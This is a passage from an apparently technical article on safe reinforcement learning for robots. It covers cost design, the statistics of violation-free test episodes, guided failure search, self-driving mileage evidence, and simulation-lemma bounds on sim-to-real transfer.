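Whether an agent reaches zero violations depends on the cost it trained on. With the same algorithm, robot and task, agents either kept entering hazards or stopped, depending on whether the training cost included a margin. But AutoCost selected its networks by their extrinsic cost, so it could only make agents better at avoiding harms the benchmark already counted. If the benchmark assigns no cost to touching a vase, the search does not select for agents that avoid vases.

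He et al. also note that an expected cost of exactly zero would rule out violations at any step, because costs are never negative and so can't cancel out. An average of zero over a limited number of test episodes doesn't establish that the expected cost is zero.

### Recording the cost on a real robot

Mathematical work on transfer usually compares two decision problems with different dynamics, such as friction or motor response, but the same cost function. Any difference in cost must then come from a difference in where the robot goes. On a real robot, though, the developer also has to measure the cost.

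Safety Gym reads the exact positions of the robot and every hazard from the physics engine and calculates the distance between them. Ray and colleagues also compute the robot's default lidar readings from the list of objects rather than by tracing rays. Each kind of object has separate readings, so a hazard never registers as a vase. A real delivery robot has to detect a puddle with a camera, and the puddle has no exact centre or radius.

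A developer who compares the cost recorded on a real robot with the simulator's cost is therefore looking at two gaps at once:

$$\hat{J}_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}} = (J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}}) + (\hat{J}_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{real}})$$

J_sim is the expected cost return in the simulator, J_real is the cost return that a perfect observer would count in the real world, and Ĵ_real is the cost return that the robot's sensors record. Transfer theory with a shared cost function deals only with the gap between J_sim and J_real. The gap between J_real and Ĵ_real is measurement error, which can hide the failures that matter. If the robot's camera can't detect shallow puddles, the policy drives through them and the cost detector, which uses the same camera, records nothing. The robot could spend ten steps of every episode in water and still report a cost of zero. To catch this, the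 developer needs an independent measurement, such as an overhead camera or a person who watches the trials.

### How far a better cost function would help

Defenders of these benchmarks can fairly reply that a narrow cost is good enough for comparing algorithms, because every method faces the same circles, the simulator counts violations without error, and researchers can easily repeat the test. But the rankings may still depend on the cost. The distance-based cost from He and colleagues suited the Lagrangian agent much better than it suited CPO, and EMCC reversed the order of two algorithms on PointGoal1.

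Designers can also write richer costs. Ray and colleagues consider the objection that constraints merely move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. They reply that developers can learn cost functions from human data, as is already done with rewards. They also expect some costs to carry over between tasks, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. The *Cost Function* page in the documentation for MASA, a software library, describes constraints that keep counters or other internal states during an episode. A designer could use one to limit the number of consecutive steps in a hazard.

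This answers the objection to constrained reinforcement learning in general, but it doesn't make the existing scores more informative. For a delivery robot, a designer might assign costs to the force of a collision and to speed near pedestrians, with a separate limit for each so that the agent cannot offset more of one with less of the other. That would be a new constrained problem, and SafeDreamer's near-zero cost on PointGoal1 is not evidence that an agent could solve it. The robot would also need sensors that can measure force and recognise pedestrians. Any harm the designer did not think to include would still add nothing to the measured cost.

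## How much a record without violations proves

Even if the simulator copied the real world perfectly and the cost function counted every harm that matters, a developer would know the policy only from a limited number of test episodes. Huang and colleagues ran ten episodes for each evaluation of SafeDreamer. A policy that completes all ten without a violation may still fail often.

### The bound after a clean record

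Let p be the probability that an episode contains at least one violation. If the policy no longer changes and each episode starts from a fresh random layout, the episodes are independent, and the probability that n of them in a row are clean is (1 − p)^n. A high p makes such a record unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce it less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value that remains solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

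$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is the upper bound on p at 95 per cent confidence. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Clean episodes | Exact upper bound on p | Approximation 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
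| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Ten clean episodes therefore can't rule out a policy that enters a hazard in one episode out of four. The bound is weaker for a result that is near zero but not zero. An average cost of 0.1 over ten episodes could come from a single unsafe step, and one bad episode in ten is compatible with a p of up to 39.4 per cent.

The formula also requires the developer to choose n in advance. A developer who checks the results after each episode and uses them to decide when to stop needs an anytime-valid test instead.

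A policy that violates the constraint in 1 per cent of its episodes has about a 90 per cent chance (0.99^10) of passing a ten-episode check without a violation. In 1,000 uses, it would violate the constraint about ten times. If a delivery robot running this policy makes 50 trips a day, and each trip is as risky as an episode, it will commit one violation every two days on average.

One objection is that nobody judges a machine by its test record alone. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that developers of self-driving cars take many precautions before a car drives anywhere, so the useful question is how much the test miles add to the confidence they already had. The same reasoning applies to a simulated robot, but it doesn't make ten episodes more informative. Suppose a developer is initially 90 per cent sure that a policy never fails, and gives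 the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that it fails in 1 per cent of episodes. Bayes' rule lowers that 10 per cent only to 9.1 per cent after ten clean episodes, and to 0.5 per cent after 300. With ten episodes, nearly all of the developer's confidence still comes from whatever justified it before the test.

### Five training runs of ten episodes

Huang and colleagues ran each experiment five times, and each training run produced a different network. If all 50 episodes, ten per network, had no violations, the bound of 5.8 per cent would apply to the average failure probability of the five networks. A developer installs only one of them, and its ten episodes give a bound of 25.9 per cent.

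The average violation rate can be low even when one network is bad. If four of the five networks never violate a constraint and the fifth does so in 15 per cent of its episodes, the fifth still has a 20 per cent chance of completing ten episodes without a violation, in which case the experiment records none.

Five training runs provide even less evidence about what the next run will produce. Even if extensive tests had shown all five networks to be safe, the same formula with n = 5 would give an upper bound of 45 per cent on the probability that a sixth run produces an unsafe network. Lowering this bound requires more training runs, not more test episodes per network, and a training run takes far more computation than a test episode. A developer who wants to install one particular network can avoid the problem by testing that network thoroughly.

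### What an average cost hides

The bound on p reflects how many episodes are bad but not how bad they are, while the average cost return combines both. Suppose policy X spends one step in a hazard in every episode, while policy Y spends 100 steps in a hazard in one episode out of 100 and none in the rest. Both policies average one hazard step per episode.

| Measure | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
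| Average cost return | 1 | 1 |
| Episodes with a violation | 100% | 1% |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of episodes | 1 | 20 |
| Average cost of the worst 1% of episodes | 1 | 100 |

Both policies satisfy the cost limit of 2 that SafeDreamer used. In a ten-episode test, policy Y will usually record zero cost and look safer.

The last two rows show conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a measure of the tail of a distribution. If C is the cost return of an episode and q_u is the cost that a fraction u of episodes do not exceed, then

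$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_{\alpha}^{1} q_u \, du$$

With α = 0.95, conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst 5 per cent of episodes. For policy Y, one episode in 100 has a cost of 100 and the other four in the worst five have a cost of zero, so its CVaR is 20. Policy Y would fail any CVaR limit below 20.

CVaR describes the tail better, but it can't make up for missing data. The worst 5 per cent of ten episodes is half an episode. Even with 100 test episodes, policy Y's bad episode has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing, in which case the estimated CVaR is zero.

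Small samples can't strictly establish the plain average cost either. An episode of 1,000 steps can accumulate a cost of up to 1,000. If a policy fails in 25.9 per cent of episodes and each failure lasts the whole episode, its expected cost return is 259, and ten clean episodes don't exclude this. This case is extreme because the robot starts each episode outside the hazards and would have to get stuck in one almost immediately. But a developer who makes no assumption about the severity of failures needs 1,497 clean episodes to show that the expected cost return is no higher than 2.

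### Picking the best checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training. Developers often save many, test them all and keep the one with the fewest violations. Its violation count in that test is biased downward, because the selection favours networks that were lucky as well as those that were good.

Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints, each of which fails in 10 per cent of episodes, and tests each on ten separate episodes. Each checkpoint has a 35 per cent chance of a clean record, and the chance that at least one has a clean record is 99.98 per cent. The developer reports zero violations for that checkpoint, which still fails in one episode out of ten. One simple correction is to divide the 0.05 in the formula by the number of candidates. With 20 checkpoints and ten clean episodes, this raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 25.9 to 45 per cent. It is usually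 better to choose a checkpoint first and then test it on new episodes.

Huang and colleagues avoided this bias in their main comparison by recording results after a fixed 2 million training steps. Tuning on the test tasks is harder to rule out in this field. If a team adjusts the learning rate or network size until the cost on PointGoal1 falls, the final score on PointGoal1 partly reflects that search. Testing on new layouts of the same task shows whether the selected network was lucky on particular episodes, but not whether the settings suit only that task. Checking the settings requires tasks the team did not use for tuning, such as the three on which AutoCost was tested after its search.

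Choosing the safest policy also becomes harder as policies improve. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) compared 50 checkpoints of an agent that controls a simulated humanoid. In random test episodes, 36 of them never failed, so a developer would have had to pick among those 36 at random, even though their true failure rates differed.

### Searching for failures

Uesato and colleagues proposed to spend the test episodes on the situations most likely to cause a failure. They tried this in two simulators. In one, an agent drives a car on randomly generated tracks and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, the humanoid has to stand up straight from a random starting posture and fails if it falls. Failures of the finished humanoid agents were so rare that a network trained on them would have had almost nothing to learn from. The team therefore used data from earlier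 in training, when the agents failed more often:

1. During training, the program records each starting condition, how far training had progressed and whether the agent failed.
2. A neural network learns to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training.
3. To test the finished agent, the program draws many starting conditions from the normal distribution and runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk.
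4. It repeats this with new draws until the agent fails.

The team tested five agents in each simulator. For the median driving agent, random testing needed 1,000 episodes on average to find one failure, and the guided search needed five. For the median humanoid agent, the numbers were 110,000 and 33. Random testing would need about 330,000 episodes to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one failure of that agent, more than the agent used in training. Random testing took 77 hours, while the guided search took about six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

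A simpler method is to rerun the starting conditions that caused failures during training. For the median humanoid agent, this found a failure after about 10,000 episodes. For one of the five agents, it found none, because the agent had learned to handle those postures but was still vulnerable to others.

Finding a failure doesn't show how often failures occur, since the search deliberately favours hard cases. Importance sampling corrects for this. If the tester draws starting conditions from a distribution q instead of the normal distribution p_X, each failure counts with a weight:

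$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p_X(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,C_t$$

Here x_t is the starting condition of test t, and C_t is 1 if the agent fails and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose 1 per cent of layouts contain a narrow gap, and the robot fails in 10 per cent of those and nowhere else. Its true failure rate is 0.1 per cent, so 1,000 random episodes would show about one failure. If a tester puts a narrow gap in half of the 1,000 episodes, the robot will fail about 50 times. Narrow gaps are now 50 times as common as normal, so each failure counts as 1/50. The weighted total is about one failure in 1,000 episodes, which matches the true rate and has much less random error than the estimate from random episodes.

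Uesato and colleagues used their failure predictor to choose q. They then needed 750 driving episodes, instead of the 11,000 needed with random testing, to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 per cent confidence. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. They also used the method to choose among the 50 humanoid checkpoints, and the one they selected was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

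The weak point is the assumption that the finished agent fails in the same ways as its earlier versions. If training removes the old failures and introduces a new kind, the predictor will rate the situations that cause it as low-risk, and the program will rarely test them. With limited samples, the estimated failure rate will then often be too low. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at worst doubles the testing needed. A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, because the rule of three doesn't apply to episodes that aren't drawn at random from normal use.

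Older methods of rare-event simulation estimate the probability of failure in stages. Subset simulation, for instance, might estimate how often the robot comes within 20 centimetres of a hazard, then how often those episodes bring it within 10 centimetres, and then how often those closer episodes end with the robot entering the hazard. If each probability is 10 per cent, the product is 0.1 per cent, and a few hundred episodes per stage give a reasonable estimate of each. Uesato and colleagues rejected such methods because their agents produced only a binary signal, failure or no failure. Navigation benchmarks are better suited to these methods because the simulator can compute the robot's distance to every hazard. Recording this distance would also reveal near misses.

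### The same arithmetic with real miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, applies the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars, counting miles instead of episodes. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

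That is the most favourable case, because it assumes a perfect record. If the fleet causes some deaths but is 20 per cent safer than human drivers, it would have to drive 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating the difference. Injuries and ordinary crashes are much easier to study because they happen more often. A fleet needs only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that it matches the human rate.

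*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's model and two similar ones used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula. Kalra and Paddock used the normal approximation for the larger figures, but these involve nearly 100 expected deaths, enough for the approximation to work well.

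Later experience fits their conclusion. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the RAND figure. But federal data cited in *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* include the death of a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell and was hit by another vehicle. Even if this were the only death, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 1.75 per 100 million miles, above the human rate of 1.09. The company still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and the American car insurers' research institute found 81 per cent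 fewer per mile in a separate study of 50 million miles.

A developer of delivery robots faces the same limits on a smaller scale. To show that fewer than one trip in a million involves a serious injury, the developer would need about 3 million trips without a serious injury. A fleet of 100 robots, each making 50 trips a day, would take 600 days to complete them, and strictly speaking the count starts again whenever the developer retrains the policy. Kalra and Paddock conclude that road tests need support from other methods, including simulation, and that some uncertainty will remain even then.

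### What cheap episodes can settle

Simulated episodes are much easier to collect than road miles, so the statistical gap is easy to close for moderate failure rates. The 2,995 episodes needed for a bound of 0.1 per cent contain about 3 million steps, not much more than the 2 million on which each SafeDreamer vision agent trained. Tomilin and colleagues trained each agent in their fast simulator for 500 million steps but evaluated it over only 128 episodes, which could give a bound of 2.3 per cent at best. Half a million evaluation episodes of 1,000 steps would use as many steps as that training, and if none contained a violation, the bound would be six in a million. Uesato and colleagues ran 20 million humanoid episodes just to check their estimates against the true failure rate.

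A developer who has the simulator therefore has little excuse for basing a safety claim on ten episodes. They can freeze the policy, run it for thousands of new episodes, report the worst ones and use guided search to look for rarer failures. For a failure rate of one in 100 million, random testing takes a lot of computation even in a simulator, and the result depends on how well the guided search covers the possible failures.

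All these episodes come from the simulator's distribution of situations. Suppose a policy completes 3 million simulated trips without a violation, which gives an upper bound of one in a million on its failure rate in the simulator. If 1 per cent of real trips cross a wet floor, which the simulator doesn't model, and the robot slides into something on half of them, the real failure rate is 0.5 per cent, or 5,000 times the bound. Another 3 million simulated trips without a violation would halve the bound but wouldn't change the real failure rate. A guided search wouldn't find the problem either, because it can't choose a starting condition with a wet floor.

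## How errors in the model turn into violations

The robot that slides on a wet floor fails because the real floor behaves differently from the simulated one. A standard result in reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma, limits how much such differences can raise a policy's cost. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces it to a 2002 paper by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh. Applied to safety, the lemma means a policy's real cost is at most its simulated cost plus a term that grows with the mismatch between real and simulated dynamics, averaged over the states the policy visits in simulation.

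### The bound and where its factors come from

One measure of mismatch is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a wheel slips on 3 per cent of steps on the real floor and 1 per cent in the simulator, and everything else is identical, the distance is 0.02. With this measure, Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, give a version of the lemma for costs:

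$$J_{\text{real}} \le J_{\text{sim}} + \frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_0 + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

J_real and J_sim are the policy's expected total discounted costs in the real environment and the simulator, and c_max is the highest possible cost per step. ε_0 is the distance between the real and simulated starting states. ε_T is the average distance between the real and simulated next states, weighted toward early steps. The cost function is the same in both environments.

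The factor 1/(1−γ) is the sum of the discount weights 1 + γ + γ² and so on, which is 100 when γ = 0.99. It applies twice to errors in the dynamics. The proof shows why, because it first gives the exact gap for equal starting situations:

$$J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}\Big[\sum_{s'}\big(T(s'|s,a)-\tilde{T}(s'|s,a)\big)\,V(s')\Big]$$

T and T̃ are the real and simulated probabilities of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and V(s′) is the expected real cost from s′ onwards. The first 1/(1−γ) accounts for all the steps at which the simulator can be wrong. The second comes from V, which can be as high as c_max/(1−γ) because a single wrong step can put the robot in a state from which it incurs a cost at every later step. An error in the starting state is multiplied by this factor only once, since each episode has only one start.

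Suppose γ = 0.99, the maximum cost per step is 1, the starting situations are the same and the simulated cost is zero. The bound is 9,900 times the average mismatch, while the highest possible discounted cost is 100. With a mismatch of 0.001 per step, the bound allows a real discounted cost of up to 9.9. With a mismatch of 0.01, it allows up to 99.

A robot can actually reach the second figure. With γ = 0.99, the first step carries 1 per cent of the total weight, so if the simulator is completely wrong about that step and exact about all others, the average mismatch is 0.01. If the real robot's first move drops it into a pit it can't leave, it incurs a cost of 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 99.

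Longer tasks make the bound much weaker, because the allowance grows with the square of 1/(1−γ). A discount factor of 0.99 mainly weights the first few hundred steps, but an episode of PointGoal1 lasts 1,000. With γ = 0.999, a mismatch of 0.001 allows a cost of 999 out of a possible 1,000. The survey notes that errors in predicted reward do less damage than errors in the dynamics, and the same applies to predicted cost. At γ = 0.99, a cost model that is off by 0.001 at every step changes the total by at most 0.1, because its errors don't affect the robot's predicted path.

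ε_T is averaged only over states that the policy visits in simulation, so a poor model of staircases does no harm if the simulated robot avoids stairs and the simulator is accurate everywhere that robot drives. But V is the real future cost. If an unmodelled slip takes the real robot to the top of a staircase, V includes the full cost of the fall, even though the simulated robot never went near stairs.

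### Measuring mismatch as a distance

Total variation works poorly for many robot simulators because it ignores how far apart two outcomes are. Suppose the simulator computes a single next position, and the real robot always stops 1 millimetre beyond it. The two distributions don't overlap, so the total variation distance is 1, the same as if the robot always stopped a kilometre away. The bound is then 9,900, far above the maximum cost of 100.

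As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, use the Wasserstein distance instead. It is the average distance by which one would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other, and in this example it is 1 millimetre. They consider domain randomization, where ξ stands for the physical parameters of one simulator:

$$J_{\text{real}} \le \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J_{\xi}\big] + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[W_{\xi}(s,a)\big]$$

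J_ξ is the policy's cost in simulator ξ. W_ξ(s,a) is the Wasserstein distance between the simulator's next state and the real one, averaged over the states the policy visits in that simulator. The Lipschitz constant L_C is the most the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between two states.

Only one factor of 1/(1−γ) appears explicitly here, but L_C can contain another. On an open floor, a robot that is slightly off course can correct its position, so L_C is small. If L_C is 10 per metre and γ = 0.99, an error of 1 millimetre per step adds at most 0.99 to the discounted cost. Beside a staircase, a robot that incurs no cost may be only 1 centimetre from one that incurs a cost at every later step. The future cost then changes by up to 100 within that centimetre, so L_C is 10,000 per metre. For the same error of 1 millimetre per step, the bound on the added cost is 990, which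 again exceeds the maximum.

### The world model and the simulator

For an agent such as SafeDreamer, which trains in a world model, the error in the predicted cost has two parts:

$$J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{model}} = (J_{\text{sim}} - J_{\text{model}}) + (J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}})$$

J_model is the cost the world model predicts for the policy. Developers can find the difference between J_sim and J_model by evaluating the policy in the simulator. If the world model predicts no cost and the robot then spends 20 steps per episode in simulated hazards, they see the error at once. SafeDreamer's near-zero scores come from such evaluations, so they are evidence that errors in the world model caused few violations in the simulator.

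The difference between J_real and J_sim doesn't appear in any simulated test. Suppose the simulated motor stops immediately and the real one takes three time steps to stop. The world model learns the simulator's behaviour, the policy learns to brake at the last moment, and both predicted and simulated cost are zero. A larger network or more simulator data would make the world model copy the inaccurate motor more closely. Huang and colleagues found that SafeDreamer was more likely to reach zero cost when its world model was accurate, but they measured accuracy against the simulator.

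An agent that learned its world model from a physical robot's experience would avoid the simulator's errors, but the model would still have its own. The robot would also have to go through unsafe events to collect the data, and simulators are meant to avoid that danger.

### How training finds errors that hide danger

A simulator's average accuracy can be a poor guide to its accuracy for a trained policy, because training selects the policy with the highest reward among those that appear to satisfy the constraint. If an error makes a dangerous shortcut look safe, training favors policies that take it. An error that makes a safe route look dangerous reduces reward but causes no violations, because the policy avoids that route.

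For example, suppose a delivery robot can choose among 20 shortcuts, each of which would in reality put it in a hazard for ten steps. The simulator is right about 19 of them but models the kerb beside the last one incorrectly and shows no cost there. Averaged over all the shortcuts, the simulator underestimates the time in a hazard by only half a step, but the trained policy always takes the last shortcut and spends ten steps in a hazard. Choosing the best of many checkpoints has a similar effect, except that running more simulated test episodes doesn't reveal the kerb error, because it is the same in every episode.

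World models have an additional weakness because they learn from episodes that earlier policies collected. A second version of the simulation lemma in the survey has one term for the model's error on its training data and another for the difference between the new policy and the policy that collected the data. The second term grows as the new policy moves away from situations covered by the data. SafeDreamer can correct its world model with new data from the simulator. When the agent exploits an error in the world model, it incurs cost in the simulator, and those episodes become training data. Nothing in this process corrects errors in the simulator itself. Longer training can make transfer worse, since it gives the policy more opportunities to find such errors while its simulated score improves.

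### Policies without a margin

Policies often end up close to the cost limit because risky shortcuts tend to earn more reward, and a Lagrangian method lowers its penalty whenever the cost falls below the limit. In Tomilin and colleagues' comparison, for example, most of the safety methods finished within 0.2 of the limit on the easiest Point Goal task. If the simulator underestimates the cost of such a policy even slightly, the real cost exceeds the limit.

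In a small example, As and colleagues prove that this can happen however accurate the simulators are. An agent makes one choice, after which it lands either in a bad state, where it earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1 at every later step, or in a neutral state, where it gets neither. The bolder of its two actions makes the bad state slightly more likely. In reality, both actions are slightly more likely to lead to the bad state than they are in the simulators. The table uses γ = 0.99, an error of one percentage point and a cost limit of 50.49.

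| Action | Chance of bad state, simulated | Simulated cost | Chance of bad state, real | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolder | 51% | 50.49 | 52% | 51.48 |
| More cautious | 50% | 49.50 | 51% | 50.49 |

Training selects the bolder action because it earns more reward and exactly meets the limit in simulation. In reality the bolder action exceeds the limit, and only the cautious action is acceptable. Domain randomization doesn't help, because all the simulators underestimate the danger by the same amount. But the excess is only 2 per cent, and it shrinks with the simulator's error. The example proves that a policy at the limit can violate the constraint however small the simulator's error is, but not that small errors lead to large violations.

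If the deployment limit is well above zero, a policy with near-zero simulated cost can tolerate more model error than one just under the limit, although both require a very accurate model. A limit of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 corresponds to about 2.5 on the discounted scale of 100. With a simulated cost of zero, the total variation bound guarantees compliance up to an average mismatch of about 0.00025, or one step in 4,000. A policy that averages 24.9 unsafe steps has a margin of only 0.01 on the same scale, which allows a mismatch of about one step in a million.

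The advantage disappears if the deployment limit is also zero. It means little for a policy that stays far below the cost limit but passes very close to hazards.

### What the safety guarantee assumes

As and colleagues turn their bound into a guarantee by adding a penalty to the training cost in states where the simulators may be wrong. The penalty at each state is at least as large as the mismatch term in the bound, so the penalised simulated cost is at least as high as the real cost. If the penalised cost stays below the limit in simulation, the real cost must too. The guarantee covers any policy that meets the penalised limit, even if its reward is not the best possible. It applies to expected cost, so individual episodes can still exceed the limit.

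| Assumption | Example of how it can fail |
|---|---|
| The cost function, state space and starting situations are the same in simulation and reality | The robot's camera misses some puddles, or real trips start in places the simulator doesn't contain |
| Expected future cost changes gradually between neighbouring states | The cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard |
| The penalty covers the largest mismatch between any of the simulators and the real world | None of the simulators includes a wet floor |
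| Some policy can meet the limit with the penalty included | The penalty is so large that every useful route exceeds the limit |

Safety-Gymnasium's default hazard cost generally breaks the second assumption in this way. A designer can fix this by using a cost that rises gradually near the edge.

The third assumption is harder to satisfy. The exact penalty depends on the real dynamics and the Lipschitz constant L_C, both of which are unknown without data from the real system. As and colleagues acknowledge this and instead estimate the penalty from how much a group of simulators' predictions of the next state differ. To prove that the estimate is large enough with high probability, they also assume that the state space is bounded and that the simulated next states vary by at least some minimum amount. The developer must also multiply the difference between predictions by a suitable constant.

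Most importantly, the real dynamics must be close to the average of the randomised simulators. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which As and colleagues use to measure closeness here, becomes infinite if the real world can produce an outcome that has zero probability in every simulator. If all the simulators have dry floors with slightly different friction, they may predict almost the same stopping point for the robot. The penalty is then small, and the guarantee doesn't apply to the wet floor. Disagreement between simulators reflects uncertainty about the parameters the developer thought to vary, but doesn't reveal an effect missing from all of them.

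Another recent result makes the role of real data explicit. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026), the policy receives an estimate of the environment's parameters as an extra input. The estimate improves with the amount of real data, N_real, and the bound is

$$J_{\text{real}} \le d + L_c\,\varepsilon(N_{\text{real}})$$

where d is the cost limit used in training, L_c is a Lipschitz constant of the cost and ε(N_real) is the expected distance between the estimated and true parameters. If the future cost changes by at most 50 per unit of friction and the estimate is off by 0.02, the real cost can exceed the limit by at most 1. Enough data could make this excess negligible. However, the bound presupposes that some setting of the parameters describes the real environment. A model with one friction value for the whole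 building can't represent a single wet corridor, no matter how much data the robot collects.

Tangri and Calliess use the simulation lemma only to estimate how much real data their statistical safety test will need. Their safety guarantee comes from that test, so it holds even if the simulator is poor.

### A guarantee for a drone with a tracking controller

Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, study a case in which the developer knows what the training model leaves out. They train a policy to fly a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors that moves sideways by tilting. The simplified training model contains only position and velocity and lets the drone take any tilt instantly. In the full model, the policy requests a tilt and a conventional controller turns the drone towards it. The policy is "zero-shot"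 because it receives no further training before deployment.

They also use a stricter definition of safety than a limit on average cost. The drone must stay inside a safe region for the whole flight, with at least a specified probability:

$$P(\text{safe throughout}) \ge 1 - \delta - \frac{L\,(e_0 + \beta D)}{1-\alpha}$$

The proof has three steps:

1. In the simplified model, the expected number of unsafe steps per flight is at most δ. The probability of a flight with any unsafe step is therefore also at most δ.
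2. At each step, the simplified and full models differ by at most L times the tracking error, which is the difference between the requested and actual tilt. L is the most that the probabilities of the next position and velocity can change per unit of tilt.
3. The tracking error starts at e_0. At every step, the controller reduces it to a fraction α of its previous value, and each change in the requested tilt adds β times the size of that change. D limits the total of all these changes. Adding up the errors over the flight gives the last term of the formula.

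Suppose δ = 0.025, L = 0.1 per radian, α = 0.8, β = 0.5, and the drone starts with no tracking error. If the requested tilt changes by a total of 2 radians during the flight, the last term is 0.5 and the guaranteed probability of safety is 47.5 per cent. If it changes by 4 radians, the term is 1 and the bound no longer guarantees any probability of safety. A long flight with continual corrections can therefore lose its guarantee even if each correction is small. A controller with α = 0.5 would raise the guarantee for the 2-radian flight to 77.5 per cent.

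By the first step of the proof, an expected cost of 0.04, the average that SafeDreamer reached in Car-Racing, means that at most 4 per cent of episodes contain a violation, provided that the measured average is close to the true one. An expected cost of 25, or even SafeDreamer's limit of 2, gives no bound on that percentage. Rabiei and colleagues suggest setting a stricter limit in training than the developer needs in deployment, to leave room for the loss from imperfect tracking.

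They tested the idea on a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. It had to fly to a target at a horizontal position of 9 without going beyond 9, so any overshoot was a violation. They varied the controller's natural frequency, which determines how fast it responds, from 2 to 12 radians per second, and its damping ratio, which determines how well it suppresses oscillation, from 0.2 to 1.0. For each combination, they ran 100 flights from different starting conditions. Violations occurred only when the frequency was 5 or lower and the damping ratio was 0.6 or lower. Tracking errors were also largest in this range.

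This supports the predicted connection between tracking and safety, but is a limited test of the guarantee. Even after 100 flights without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. Rabiei and colleagues report failure rates and tracking errors but do not calculate the bound to compare them with, and they say the effect of changes in the requested tilt is hard to isolate.

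The training also departs from the theorem. The theorem requires the total expected cost of a flight to stay below δ, which the paper sets at 0.025. Training instead compares 0.025 with the discounted cost divided by the number of steps, which would allow a total discounted cost of 5 in a flight of 200 steps. The equations for the simulated drone also contain no random noise. Any difference in tilt then leads to a definite difference in velocity, so the total variation distance is 1 even for tiny errors, and strictly speaking no finite L exists. The theorem therefore can't explain the good results at high controller settings.

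Both models in the experiment are simulations, and the theorem covers only the error from ignoring how the drone turns. It assumes that the simplified model would be exact if the drone held every requested tilt perfectly. A gust of wind or an incorrect mass breaks this assumption, however well the controller tracks the requested tilt. The approach is most useful when a developer has good reason to think that one known simplification causes most of the model's error.

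### How seriously to take a large bound

All these formulas describe the worst case, so a large bound doesn't mean a policy will fail. Modern simulators have produced policies that worked on several kinds of robot without further training, which As and colleagues take as a sign that the simulators are reasonably faithful. If a mismatch of 0.01 usually led to a cost of 99, such successes would be very rare.

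The arithmetic in the reply is correct. The table below assumes that the simulated cost is zero, γ = 0.99, the mismatch is the same at every step, and every error puts the robot in a hazard.

| What happens after an error | Real cost, mismatch 0.001 | Real cost, mismatch 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| The robot leaves the hazard after 1 step | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| The robot leaves after 10 steps | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| The robot never leaves | 9.0 | 49.7 |
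| *Upper bound from the simulation lemma* | *9.9* | *99* |

If the robot recovers immediately, the actual cost is about a hundredth of the bound. It would be lower still in practice, because many errors happen far from any hazard and some make the robot safer. Even if the robot never recovers, a mismatch of 0.01 produces only half the cost the bound allows, because a robot that is already stuck can't get stuck again. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) improves the standard result in a similar way. Its bound grows less than proportionally with the mismatch and is the tightest possible, including its constants.

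The formulas are loose mainly because they lack information about the real world, which better mathematics can't supply. They use only the size of the mismatch between simulation and reality, so they have to cover the case where the robot falls down the stairs as well as the case where it slips and drives on. Successful transfers of other robots don't show which case applies, since a robot can complete its task and still touch things it should avoid.

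A developer who relies on the simulator therefore needs separate evidence about the consequences of its errors. For the delivery robot, the developer needs to know where it might slip, how far it would slide and whether it could recover before it hit something. A mismatch of 0.01 may be tolerable if the robot recovers within a step or two, but even 0.001 may be too much if the route passes an open staircase.

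## Experiments that change the simulator after training

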